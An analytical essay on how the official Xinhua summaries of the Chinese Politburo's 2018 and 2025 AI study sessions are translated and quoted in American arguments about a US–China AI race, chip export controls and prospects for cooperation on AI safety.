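# How the Chinese Politburo's AI study sessions are used in arguments about a US–China AI race and cooperation

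## What the two official summaries say

The Politburo is the group of about two dozen senior leaders at the head of the Chinese Communist Party, under General Secretary Xi Jinping. Several times a year it holds a study session on one subject, usually with a lecture by an expert and a speech by Xi. It held sessions on artificial intelligence on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025. The party releases no transcripts of these sessions, but the state news agency, Xinhua, publishes official summaries, or readouts.

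Western officials, analysts and campaigners quote these readouts when they argue about whether the United States and China are in a race to build powerful AI. Some take them as evidence that China is competing to lead in AI, and conclude that the United States must stay ahead. Others take them as evidence that China's leaders worry about the risks and might be open to talks on safety. A third view is that the readouts mainly show a drive to spread AI through the Chinese economy. The 2025 readout is only about 700 words long in English.

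### The study session as an institution

Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, started the sessions in December 2002, shortly after becoming party leader. *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (Lu 2007) examines the first 43 and describes a two-hour format: two 40-minute lectures, a half-hour discussion among the members, and a ten-minute summary by Hu. The sessions have kept this outline under Xi, but most entries in the official list, People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, now show a single lecturer, and at a few sessions Politburo members gave the talks themselves.

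*The CCP's Shifting Priorities* (Hart, 2021) counted 151 sessions up to mid-2021, about eight a year, usually held on the same day as the Politburo's monthly meeting. The pace has dropped since then, and People's Daily Online lists only five for 2025. Besides AI, the sessions cover subjects such as party discipline, religion and disaster relief. The interest in particular technologies came with Xi. Hart found that sessions on science under Hu tended to deal with broad strategy, while Xi's Politburo has studied big data, blockchain and quantum technology as well as AI.

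Very little in these meetings is spontaneous. Lu described a process in which the party's central offices choose the topic and a ministry assembles a research team, which usually has three months to write the lecture. Officials approve the text and then attend two or three full rehearsals, where they comment even on the lecturer's volume and pacing. Hart thinks Xi probably has the final say on topics. An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk argues that organisers pick lecturers to say what Xi already expects to hear.

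Politburo members may well learn something from the study sessions, but Lu says the sessions also serve to show lower officials what the leadership cares about, publicise new policies, build agreement at the top, and make the leaders look studious. Staff of the party's General Office told Chinese reporters that the sessions matter more for getting decisions carried out than for improving them. The Center for Strategic Translation's glossary likewise explains the choice of topics as a signal to cadres, the party's officials, across the country. A readout is therefore aimed mainly at Chinese officials, and much less at foreign governments.

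People have also long quoted the sessions for their own ends. Lu observed in 2007 that several sessions on law had given Chinese advocates of legal reform an opening to claim the leadership's support. Foreigners who cite the AI sessions use them in much the same way.

### October 2018

The lecturer in 2018 was Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, notes in its *Translation* (2018) that Gao also sat on a committee the government had set up earlier that year to help carry out its national AI plan. ChinaTalk adds that Gao is better known as director of Shenzhen's Peng Cheng Laboratory, which has military links, and that he co-wrote a 2021 paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

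The national plan is the New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017. Its opening, in China's State Council's *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017), describes AI as a new focus of international competition and sets the aim of building a first-mover advantage for China. The 2018 readout borrows directly from the plan. Both documents attribute AI's progress to mobile internet, big data, supercomputing, sensor networks and brain science, then list the same five traits of the new AI in the same order, starting with deep learning. Xinhua attributes this passage to Xi, but it was stock language that the government had been using for more than a year.

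Xinhua's report opens with the economy and whether China can seize the opportunities of a new industrial revolution. Xi compared AI to the lead goose of a flock because it pulls other fields along, and called its faster development a way to "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition". In a long passage on research that follows, he urged scientists into the "no man's land" at the frontier and said he wanted China in the front ranks of AI theory, with core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". He mentioned China's shortcomings without specifying them, and said its advantages were vast quantities of data and the size of its market.

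The rest of the readout is mostly about uses of AI. Xi covered industrial upgrading, infrastructure, education, medicine, housing, transport, elder care, government services, smart cities, public security and the environment. Two sentences on risk follow in the same paragraph. Xi called for work to analyse and prevent "potential risks", safeguard the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also asked for research on legal, ethical and social questions, and for laws and ethical principles. The readout ends with an instruction for leading officials at all levels to study the technology.

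### April 2025

Zheng Nanning, who lectured in 2025, is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University and a specialist in computer vision. In 1986 he co-founded an institute there that Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* describes as China's first dedicated AI research institution. He later started a national competition for self-driving vehicles. ChinaTalk notes that he has called AI a double-edged sword and asked for help from philosophy and law in dealing with its risks.

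ChinaTalk described DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models impressed the world in late 2024 and early 2025, as the obvious prompt for the session. This is a reasonable guess based on timing, since preparations that began in January would have ended in April. Washington was also restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China at the time, and a draft US rule sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI computing power. The newsletter Sinocism described the session as bad news for the American chipmaker Nvidia and good news for its Chinese rival Huawei, and said the readout's last paragraph looked like a clever response to the draft rule.

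Official media gave English readers few details of the 2018 session, but in 2025 Xinhua published a full English version, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI*. It begins with the two themes of the Chinese headline, self-reliance and practical application, and with a call to use the "new system" for mobilising resources nationwide, a party term for concentrating state resources on a chosen goal. It says AI development should be "healthy and orderly", as well as beneficial, safe and fair.

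After Zheng's lecture and the discussion, Xi said that China's AI had advanced across the board but still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. He said the country had to face these gaps and keep the initiative in both the development and the governance of AI. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* prints the Chinese text, which includes the sentence about these weaknesses, beside an English translation. *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lacks that sentence, so Xi sounds slightly more confident in it.

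The summary then turns to competition. To "gain a head start and secure a competitive edge", in Xinhua's English (other translators choose stronger or weaker words), China needed breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools. Xi named high-end chips and basic software as technologies China had to master, and wanted hardware and software that work together and that China controls. He also wanted AI to speed up research in every other science. The next paragraph lists what China already has: data, a complete industrial system, many places to apply AI and a large market. It calls for companies to lead in linking research to industry, and for the state to coordinate computing infrastructure and open up data. A paragraph on policy support covers intellectual property, taxes, government procurement, AI education at every stage of schooling and careers for researchers.

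Xi discusses risk only after this, in a two-sentence paragraph, and ends with a three-sentence paragraph on the rest of the world.

### The two readouts compared

The quotations in the table are from DigiChina's translation for 2018 and from Xinhua's own English for 2025.

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition"; front ranks in AI theory | "gain a head start and secure a competitive edge"; keep the initiative in development and governance |
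| Self-reliance | Core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" | In the headline; chips and basic software named; a system that is "autonomous, controllable" |
| Applications | Industry, and at length health, education, elder care, city management and public security | In the headline; industry and scientific research, with companies in the lead |
| Risk | "potential risks"; laws and ethics; "secure, reliable, and controllable" | "risks and challenges not seen before"; laws and ethics; monitoring, early warning and emergency response; "safety, reliability and controllability" |
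| International cooperation | Nothing | Closing paragraph: AI as a public good, help for the Global South, shared governance rules and standards |
| Not mentioned | AGI, language models, the United States by name | AGI, language models, the United States by name |

The clearest change is in the language on risk. In 2018 Xi spoke of potential risks. In 2025 he spoke of "unprecedented" opportunities and, in CSIS's translation, "unprecedented" risks. The Chinese puts the opportunities first and uses a matched pair of phrases, *qian suo wei you* (never before had) for the opportunities and *qian suo wei yu* (never before met) for the risks. The 2025 summary also includes a call for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response, which the 2018 summary lacks. ChinaTalk judged this call much more specific than earlier policy statements. Regulation also became part of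 the session's topic, which changed from the "current status and trends" of AI in 2018 to strengthening its "development and regulation" in 2025.

The paragraph on international cooperation is entirely new. In it, Xi said that AI can be a public good that benefits humanity, a phrase whose translation and meaning are disputed. He called for broad cooperation and for helping countries in the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) build their own technical capacity. He also wanted countries to align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to agree on a global framework soon.

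Much of the rest of the 2025 summary was already in the 2018 one. The most important example is the phrase "secure, reliable, and controllable", which is easy to mistake for a sign of new concern. English versions of the 2025 summary use "safe" or "safety" where DigiChina's translation of the 2018 summary uses "secure", but the Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both, and the phrase is the same. The 2018 summary also included the request for laws and ethical rules, the worry about basic research and core technology, and the confidence in China's data and market. These passages in the 2025 text are evidence of a settled position, and quoting them cannot show that Xi changed his mind after DeepSeek or ChatGPT.

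The 2025 readout is more specific about the economy than the 2018 one, and it mentions chips and computing infrastructure by name. Geopolitechs considers its line about companies leading innovation the top leadership's first explicit endorsement of that approach, in a country that has traditionally relied on universities and state institutes. The 2025 readout drops the long 2018 passage on public services and the reference to national security in the sentence about risk.

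State media emphasized different things in their English coverage of the two sessions. *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (Cao, 2018), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, led with economic growth. In 2025, the paper's front-page subheading above *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025) was about first-mover advantage and a competitive edge. These were editorial choices, since both readouts contained the competitive language and an editor could have led with it in 2018 too.

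Both summaries omit several topics that later commentary brings to them. Neither mentions AGI or language models, although by April 2025 ChatGPT was more than two years old and DeepSeek's models were probably the reason for the meeting. Xi discussed competition and chips but did not name a competitor or mention American export controls. He called the risks unprecedented but gave no examples. The summaries also omit the armed forces, partly because of which meetings they cover. At the Politburo's session on defence modernisation on 30 July 2026, Xi called for wider military use of unmanned and intelligent technology, as reported in Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026).

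## Quoted as evidence that China means to lead in AI

The argument for a race usually has four steps, though people rarely state them all. It holds that Xi told the Politburo China should be at the front of AI, that what he tells the Politburo is what the leadership intends, that a leadership with that intention is racing the United States, and that the United States must therefore do something in particular, such as spend more on military AI or stop selling China chips. The readouts are good evidence of what Xi said and fairly good evidence of what he wants, but much weaker evidence of what kind of race China is running. Any conclusion about American policy also needs premises that the readouts don't supply.

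### From Xi's speech to the Pentagon

On the day of the 2018 session, Bill Bishop (2018) told subscribers to his newsletter, Sinocism, that Xi had made clear China's goal to "seize the commanding heights of AI". He added that the party saw AI as the main technology battleground of the future, with huge economic, social and military advantages for the winner. The South China Morning Post described Xi's comments as showing a "continued ambition for technological dominance". Gitter, Bowie and Callan (2018), in their *Weekly Report* on Chinese politics, described AI as a tool for China "to win in global competition".

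Some of this wording is close to the Chinese. "Commanding heights" is a fair translation of *zhigaodian*, which DigiChina renders as "high ground", though Xi applied it to critical and core technologies. "Win in global competition" leaves out "the initiative" (*zhudongquan*), which is what Xi spoke of winning, or gaining. A country can have the initiative in a contest that nobody has yet won. The commentators themselves added the references to dominance and military advantage.

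Gregory Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, military researchers and company executives. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), his paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that China's leaders want global leadership in AI and less dependence on imported technology. His main evidence was the Politburo study session. He quoted Xi's line about marching "in the front ranks" of AI theory and another about keeping core technologies in Chinese hands.

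Allen's quotations match DigiChina's translation except for an extra "AI" before "core technologies". The addition is harmless, because "in this important field of AI" in the Chinese sentence covers both the theory and the technologies. The Chinese text is less clear about global leadership. The version in a collection of Xi's remarks on science from the Chinese Academy of Sciences has *zou zai qianmian*, literally "walk at the front", which could mean ahead of everyone or among the leaders. The explicit target of "world-leading levels" comes from the government's 2017 AI plan, and Allen credits it to the plan. He uses the study session as evidence that the leadership still held to the plan's goals fifteen months later, which the readout supports well.

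Allen supported the military side of his case with other evidence, citing a Chinese general who wanted to use "intelligent technology" to narrow the gap with leading armed forces, an arms-company executive who expected autonomous weapons to be commonplace by 2025, and the 2017 plan's call to bring AI quickly into defence. He also found that Chinese officials were worried about an AI arms race. One told him that AI weapons might make states more willing to attack each other.

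Mark Esper, then US secretary of defence, quoted the same line from Xi on 5 November 2019, in a speech to a commission that Congress had set up to study AI and national security. The Pentagon published the transcript as *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. Esper argued that whichever nation harnessed AI first would have a decisive advantage on the battlefield for many years. "We have to get there first," he said. Soon afterwards, before quoting Xi, he said that Beijing intended to lead the world in AI by 2030.

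In the transcript, Esper quotes Xi as wanting China in the front ranks of "theoretical research and this important area of AI". DigiChina's translation and Allen's paper both have "theoretical research in this important area of AI", and the Chinese clearly means "in". The change makes Xi appear to claim the front rank in AI as a whole, when in this clause he was asking for it in theoretical research. "In" and "and" sound alike, so this could be a slip by Esper or the transcriber. Esper's use of the line matters more than the wrong word, because he applied it to war when Xi was talking about basic research, in a passage about scientists.

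Esper's speechwriters had probably read Allen's CNAS paper. Both the paper and the speech have an extra "AI" in the phrase about core technologies, and Esper's remarks on Chinese drone exports and on "low cost, long-range, autonomous and unmanned submarines" follow the paper almost word for word. The speech leaves out Allen's account of Chinese fears about an arms race and his long discussion of China's weaknesses in chips, software and top researchers. In the question period, Esper called AI "the space race". Xi, however, was describing a position that China should reach and hold, and nothing in his sentence corresponds to the finish line of a space race.

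Esper wanted steady funding from Congress and more help from technology companies, some of which had doubts about military work. Xi's views on AI theory are not a strong reason for either, though there may be good reasons for both.

Xi's competitive vocabulary was also quite ordinary. In a May 2018 speech on science in general, included in the Chinese Academy of Sciences collection, he told members of the national academies to seize the commanding heights of scientific and technological competition and to keep the initiative in innovation firmly in China's own hands. The repetition is a reason to take the ambition seriously, but also to doubt that the study session marked a special decision to race for AI.

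### "Win superiority" or "gain an advantage"

CSET and CSIS translated the 2025 readout's main competitive phrase, *zhanling xianji, yingde youshi*, differently. CSET chose "seize this critical moment and win superiority", and wrote in its introduction that Xi stressed the importance of superiority in AI. CSIS chose "take the lead and gain an advantage", which is closer to the "head start" and "competitive edge" in Xinhua's English wording.

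*Youshi* is an everyday word for an advantage or a strong point. Xi also uses it in the first paragraph of the readout to describe China's system for mobilising national resources, and there CSET itself translates it as "advantages". "Superiority" is a possible translation in a sentence about competition, but it suggests dominance over a rival, which the Chinese word does not necessarily imply. *Xianji*, in the other half of the phrase, means an opening that one takes before others do. CSET's "critical moment" is the mildest of the three translations and leaves out the idea of acting before others.

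Even in the mildest translation, Xi is talking about competition, since an advantage has to be over someone. But quoting the phrase alone leaves out his point that China must make breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to get this advantage. He would be unlikely to say that if he thought victory was close.

### Quoting weakness to argue for export controls

By the end of 2025, American supporters of export controls (US and allied limits on selling China advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment) were more interested in Xi's admission that China was behind. Tarun Chhabra (2025), head of national security at the American AI company Anthropic, cited it that December in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He said Xi had underlined the party's commitment to leading in AI but had conceded a weakness in "basic theory and key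 core technologies" and urged the party to "face up to the gap".

Chhabra thought that gap was mainly in chips. He estimated that the best American-designed AI chips were around four times as capable as China's best and were produced in perhaps a hundred times the quantity. He thought the main question for American policy was how to keep China behind for as long as possible. He wanted Washington to keep withholding Nvidia's Blackwell chips, refuse sales of the somewhat older H200 class, tighten the limits on equipment and stop Chinese firms from renting computing power abroad. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that such rules would hold back, but Chhabra replied that the company had put national security ahead of near-term profit when it barred Chinese-owned customers.

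The quotation is genuine, although CSET's translation leaves out the sentence about weaknesses. Xi names high-end chips in the next paragraph, so it is also reasonable to link the gap to chips, but he does not say which country China is behind.

In the testimony, Chhabra quotes Xi as wanting to "firmly seize the initiative in AI", with an ellipsis in place of the next words, "development and governance". Xi's sentence also calls for better regulation of AI, so the cut makes him sound more single-minded than he was.

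Chhabra also calls the passage a "rare admission of vulnerability", but Xi regularly names shortcomings to demand more effort. In the speech to the academies in May 2018, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences reprints, he said basic research was still a marked weakness, listed high-end chips and basic software among the bottlenecks, and said China had not fundamentally escaped its dependence on others for core technologies. That July he told the party's top economic commission that China was still very far behind advanced international levels. The 2025 passage is still evidence that he thought China was behind, but it does not show that he was newly alarmed.

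Matt Pottinger (2026) used the same words more narrowly in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*. Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, was asking a House committee in January 2026 to help reverse the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that China was only "nanoseconds behind". Pottinger replied that China's own leaders did not believe this, and cited Xi's instruction to "face up to the gap" as an example.

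He also had better evidence than the speech. He cited nearly $70 billion in new Chinese chip subsidies, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014, and quoted Chinese engineers who had spoken at a meeting in Beijing a few days earlier. Lin Junyang of Alibaba had given a chance of 20% at most that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and blamed the shortage of computing power. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI had said that the gap might be widening. These remarks were recent and about the question in dispute, while the summary of Xi Jinping's speech was nine months old and added only that he had a similar view.

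So the readout can support the premise that China is short of computing power, or at least that Xi thinks so. Whether controls should stay in place depends on what China would do without them, and a serious opponent disagrees with the two witnesses about that.

### Is self-reliance a reply to Washington?

Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute ended his comment on the 2025 session, published in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short specialist responses, with the words "game on for AI supremacy". Out of context, the phrase strongly suggests that China is racing to lead in AI, but Triolo thought the United States had done much to start the race. He described Xi's call for Chinese chips and software as a direct response to the threat of falling behind and to American policy, in particular the three-tier rule on access to computing power, which was due to take effect within weeks.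 He also thought Chinese leaders increasingly believed the United States was racing towards AGI to gain a decisive advantage over China and use it.

If Triolo is right, Xi's remarks on self-reliance, which American officials quote, are partly a response to American measures. Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, took this further in the same collection. He argued that the talk of initiative and self-reliance was meant to limit China's exposure to outside pressure, much as other governments were doing, and that Americans were wrong to see it as uniquely worrying.

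The history supports Triolo only in part. Self-reliance was already prominent in the 2018 readout, four years before the broad chip controls of October 2022. But American policy had some influence even then. Earlier in 2018, the United States had cut the Chinese electronics company ZTE off from American parts, bringing it close to bankruptcy. CNAS quotes Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, telling Chinese legislators that November that the ban showed why China needed its own chips and software.

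But the goal is older than the ZTE ban. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, set a target of meeting 80% of China's chip demand with domestic production by 2030. Allen judged that independence had long been the aim and that American restrictions had made it more urgent. This view fits the two readouts better than either extreme.

It also matters for the chip debate, because if self-reliance were mainly a reaction to US controls, selling China more chips might weaken its drive to replace them. Pottinger calls this hope a myth. He quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, who said that China's determination to innovate independently would not waver even if it bought Nvidia chips. As an industry lobbyist, Wei has reasons to say this whether or not it is true. But Xi repeated the goal of self-reliance at both sessions, and it predates the main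 controls, so it is unlikely to disappear if Washington relaxes them. This doesn't settle whether the controls' benefits outweigh their drawbacks, which include giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market.

### Racing to adopt AI

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in DigiChina's collection that China sees its contest with the United States as one it can win by adopting AI, "instead of a race toward the elusive artificial general intelligence". She linked China's emphasis on applications to a 2020 slogan of Xi's that puts economic value at the centre of science policy. She argued that this emphasis would also explain why the government responded to ChatGPT by improving access to data and computing power across the country rather than putting its main resources behind a few chosen AGI companies.

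The text gives Loke's reading a good deal of support. "Strongly oriented toward applications", as CSET translates it, is in the headline, and long passages in both readouts are about using AI in industry. Neither mentions AGI. But Xi also asked for breakthroughs in theory, chips and software, which a country would need for a frontier race as well. The idea that China expects to beat the United States through adoption is Loke's inference, just as supremacy was Triolo's.

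Chhabra counts adoption as part of the race, which he divides into three contests: building the most powerful models, spreading a country's technology around the world, and using AI at home, above all for national security. He says China is promoting its AI abroad because it can do that while it lacks the chips to lead at the frontier. He warns that the United States could build the best models and still lose if it is slow to use them.

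The lack of advanced chips can only be part of the explanation. The 2018 session was already mostly about applications, and Chinese firms could still buy most of the chips they wanted then. CNAS quotes a Tsinghua University report from that year that described China as strong in applications and weak in hardware and algorithms. Chinese leaders may have focused on applications from the start because China was already strong in them.

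The 2025 readout's omission of AGI is harder to use as evidence. Helen Toner of CSET noted in the DigiChina collection that the readout had none of the terms then dominating discussion in Silicon Valley, such as reasoning models, agents or superintelligence. She concluded that the leaders did not want to put these subjects at the centre, at least for an outside audience and perhaps in their own thinking. The omission counts against citing the readout as proof of a Chinese sprint to AGI, but it does not prove that no such effort exists, since a government with a secret programme would be unlikely to announce it through Xinhua.

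Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought that Beijing tacitly favoured AGI, provided that it was useful to the economy and had basic safeguards. She started from Xi's wish for AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in research, an expression that AI developers also use for leaps in what their systems can do. The Chinese phrase, *keyan fanshi biange*, refers to changing how scientists work. Costigan had other examples from the party newspaper, People's Daily, where the term has several meanings, but Xi's sentence offers little support for her case. The text is consistent with both the American view that there is a race to AGI and the American view that there is a race to adopt AI.

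### The same race, the opposite policy

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, cites both study sessions as signs that China's leaders, like America's, see AI as a contest between powers. He argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. He does not dispute that AI development poses real national security problems. He assumes for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether deregulation would help anyone win it.

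His answer is no, for three reasons. First, leads do not last. The measured gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Second, good rules need not slow companies down, because uncertainty about liability also discourages investment. Third, a country that removes its safeguards becomes less secure, because others can get dangerous capabilities more easily and very advanced systems become harder for anyone to control. If two governments each decide that the other's ambition forces them to deregulate, both become less secure.

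The readouts fit the first half of his account better than the second. Xi did place AI in a global competition. But in 2025 he asked for faster development and better regulation in the same sentence, so the text is poor evidence that the Chinese government thinks it must choose between them. It gives even less support to Americans who cite Chinese ambition as a reason to have no rules.

Abiri's argument has little bearing on export controls. Someone can agree with him about domestic safety rules and with Chhabra about chips, and Chhabra also wanted American developers to test their models before release and publish the results. Esper had concluded from similar evidence that the Pentagon needed more money. Xi's wish to be at the front of AI is a premise of all three arguments, so it does not help anyone choose between them.

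## Quoted as evidence that China takes AI risk seriously

People who quote the readouts to show that China takes AI risk seriously may mean that its leaders worry about AI in general, that they fear a catastrophe or a loss of human control, or that they would work with the United States on safety. Writers often treat these claims as one, but the readouts support them very unevenly. Xi's talk of "unprecedented" risks in 2025, and his request for laws, monitoring and early warning, are good evidence of general worry. Only two expressions, "controllability" and "emergency response", might refer to a catastrophe, and both have more ordinary meanings. The only evidence on cooperation is the closing paragraph of the 2025 readout, in which Xi calls for broad international cooperation on AI without mentioning the United States or joint work on safety.

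### The 2018 line that few people quoted

Hardly any Western writers seem to have cited the 2018 readout's passage on risk at the time as a sign of concern, and the readout contained nothing on international cooperation for them to quote. DigiChina's editors came closest, putting "healthy development" in the headline of their translation and highlighting Xi's request for legal and ethical research as one of three quotations, though they did not highlight the sentence on risk itself.

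In his CNAS paper, Gregory Allen took his evidence of Chinese fears about an arms race from sources other than Xi's speech. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said in July 2018 that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed about the threat of AI "to mankind", and that countries should cooperate to prevent it. A white paper that September from CAICT, a government think tank, urged Beijing to avoid AI arms races. A scholar at a Chinese military think tank told a private meeting that he would support something like arms control for AI, but expected it to be very hard because AI is cheap and difficult to monitor. All of this was more explicit about danger and cooperation than anything in the speech. Allen still had doubts, because China had recently backed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations but defined them so narrowly that he thought the ban would be useless.

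*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries. Its Chinese examples come mainly from scientists, a standards committee and the government's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. They do not include the Politburo session, partly because Wasil and Durgin searched for terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk", which do not appear in the readout. The 2018 line attracted more attention after the 2025 session, mostly from people who wanted to show how much or how little had changed.

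### How much more worried was Xi in 2025?

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writing in DigiChina's collection of responses, called the 2025 remarks Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". He thought the request for specific measures meant new regulation was imminent. He also thought it lent credibility to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions launched two months earlier as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

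Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, agreed that the leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented. But they concluded that Xi had put existing priorities "under a stronger spotlight" and had not changed direction. Ethics guidelines from 2021 and the national emergency plan of February 2025 already referred to mechanisms like the ones he asked for. The agencies that write China's technical standards already had detailed workplans, so it was unclear whether his speech would make them move faster.

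Helen Toner of CSET wrote in the same collection that she was most struck by how little the party's message about AI had changed since 2018, even though the technology had been transformed. She did not take this as a sign that Chinese officials were unaware of recent developments, since they had been writing rules for generative AI.

Wagner and Zhou's view fits the record best. Xi had not asked for monitoring and early warning in a speech before, but officials were already working on the subject. Xi raised AI safety at a Politburo session on national security in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards, had released a draft guide to emergencies involving generative AI in December 2024.

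However, one of Wagner and Zhou's arguments for novelty is weak. They noted that risk had a whole paragraph, when documents of this kind often give it a sentence or two, but the 2018 passage was at least as long. The paragraph also calls both the risks and the opportunities "unprecedented". Xi's request for monitoring systems is better evidence of concern than that word, because it gives officials something to do.

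### Does "controllable" mean under human control?

In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) went further than Singer had on his own, citing the readout as evidence that Chinese officials had begun to signal more explicit concern about catastrophic risks. They also cited a remark by China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, that AI might be "opening Pandora's box". They wrote that Xi had warned of unprecedented risks "from advanced AI systems".

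The readout has only "AI" here. The addition matters because researchers usually associate catastrophic risk with the most advanced systems, whereas Xi's sentence would also cover facial recognition and self-driving cars. He may well have had advanced systems in mind. Wagner and Zhou noted that he named no specific risk. They thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the session had covered extreme risks, because Chinese standards bodies and security experts were increasingly discussing them.

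The phrase that English versions now translate as "safe, reliable and controllable" is inconclusive evidence that China takes AI risk seriously. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, explained that in Chinese policy *anquan* (safety or security) can cover anything from extreme risks to cybersecurity and the control of political content. He wrote that Party leaders had used the whole phrase for years in contexts suggesting they meant national security and sovereign control over AI, not the technical safety of the systems.

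"Controllable" (*kekong*) is just as ambiguous, and the 2025 readout uses it in two senses. In the passage on chips and software, Xi wants an "autonomous, controllable" system, meaning one that does not depend on foreign suppliers. He uses the word again in the paragraph on risk, but doesn't explain who should control what. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted in a later DigiChina collection that the term can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She wrote that Xi's first known AI-specific warning about loss of control came in July 2026, almost fifteen months after the session.

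Concordia AI's analysts have sometimes taken the phrase to mean more. Ten days before the session, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used it in an essay for a party journal, and AI Safety in China took this as a sign of concern about loss of control. But Chen's essay was about threats such as espionage and terrorism, and in his paragraph on AI he complained that advanced countries were trying to stop others from catching up. His use of the phrase is at least as likely to refer to national security as to loss of control.

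Context sometimes shows what the party means by AI *anquan*. In July 2024 a major party meeting, the Third Plenum, called for oversight systems to ensure it. This was in a section on public security, near food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosafety, so Sheehan could reasonably conclude that the party meant large-scale threats to the public. But an official explanation of the decision also mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. The Politburo readout doesn't list AI alongside other dangers in this way.

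ChinaTalk's contributor linked the request for early warning and emergency response to a document that the China AI Safety and Development Association had circulated at its launch in Paris. The document called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might threaten humanity. The contributor concluded that the ideas of safety-minded experts such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan were reaching the top of the party. Xue did have access, having lectured at three study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management.

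There is a simpler explanation for the wording, though. As Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain, China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases:

- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

Xi's list is close to this standard vocabulary, which officials also use for natural disasters and epidemics, so he may not have taken it from AI researchers. His use of it suggests that he thought AI could cause some kind of public emergency, but doesn't show how large an emergency he had in mind. TC260's guide has four levels of severity and covers incidents such as tampering with a model, which could be serious without being catastrophic.

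Zhang and colleagues begin their paper with Xi's request but rely on other documents to show that China is considering catastrophic risks. The February 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework includes weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control among the risks. These documents are much better evidence for the claim than the readout, but they don't show how urgent officials think the danger is. According to a later issue of AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon.

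Commentators have also drawn opposite conclusions from the choice of lecturers. ChinaTalk's contributor was encouraged that both Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning had spoken about risk, and compared them with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two leading scientists who warn of AI catastrophe. Toner saw Zheng as an "old-school" researcher who worked outside the booming areas of AI, and took his selection as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in those areas. Concordia AI's analysts observed that Zheng had rarely discussed large models in public.

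The dates count against the more hopeful view. Gao's paper on the dangers of AGI appeared three years after his lecture, so it cannot explain why the party chose him, and in 2024 he was describing AGI as a distant possibility. Zheng warned that AI might escape control by improving itself, as AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference reported, but that was also after his lecture. He had earlier named giving machines self-awareness and emotions as one of the field's three great challenges, which suggests he was not preoccupied with losing control of them. He may have raised such risks with the Politburo anyway, but without the text of his lecture, his reputation is a poor guide to what the members heard.

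### AI as a public good

Xi said AI could be a "global public good", a term Singer thought he had borrowed from international statements on AI safety, such as the one Chinese and Western scientists signed in Venice in 2024 at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Singer argued that if Chinese leaders could adopt an idea from these meetings, there might be a narrow path to shared norms even as competition grew.

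ChinaTalk's contributor also thought the influence plausible, and traced the idea to a report whose lead author was Xue Lan. But in that report and the Venice statement, the public good is AI *safety*, because AI's dangers cross borders and everyone gains when one country reduces them. Xi was talking about the benefits of AI itself. The contributor thought Xi most likely wanted common rules that would help Chinese AI spread abroad and prevent a backlash against it. This is a strong objection to Singer's reading, since a leader can believe that AI is good for the world and want more of it as quickly as possible.

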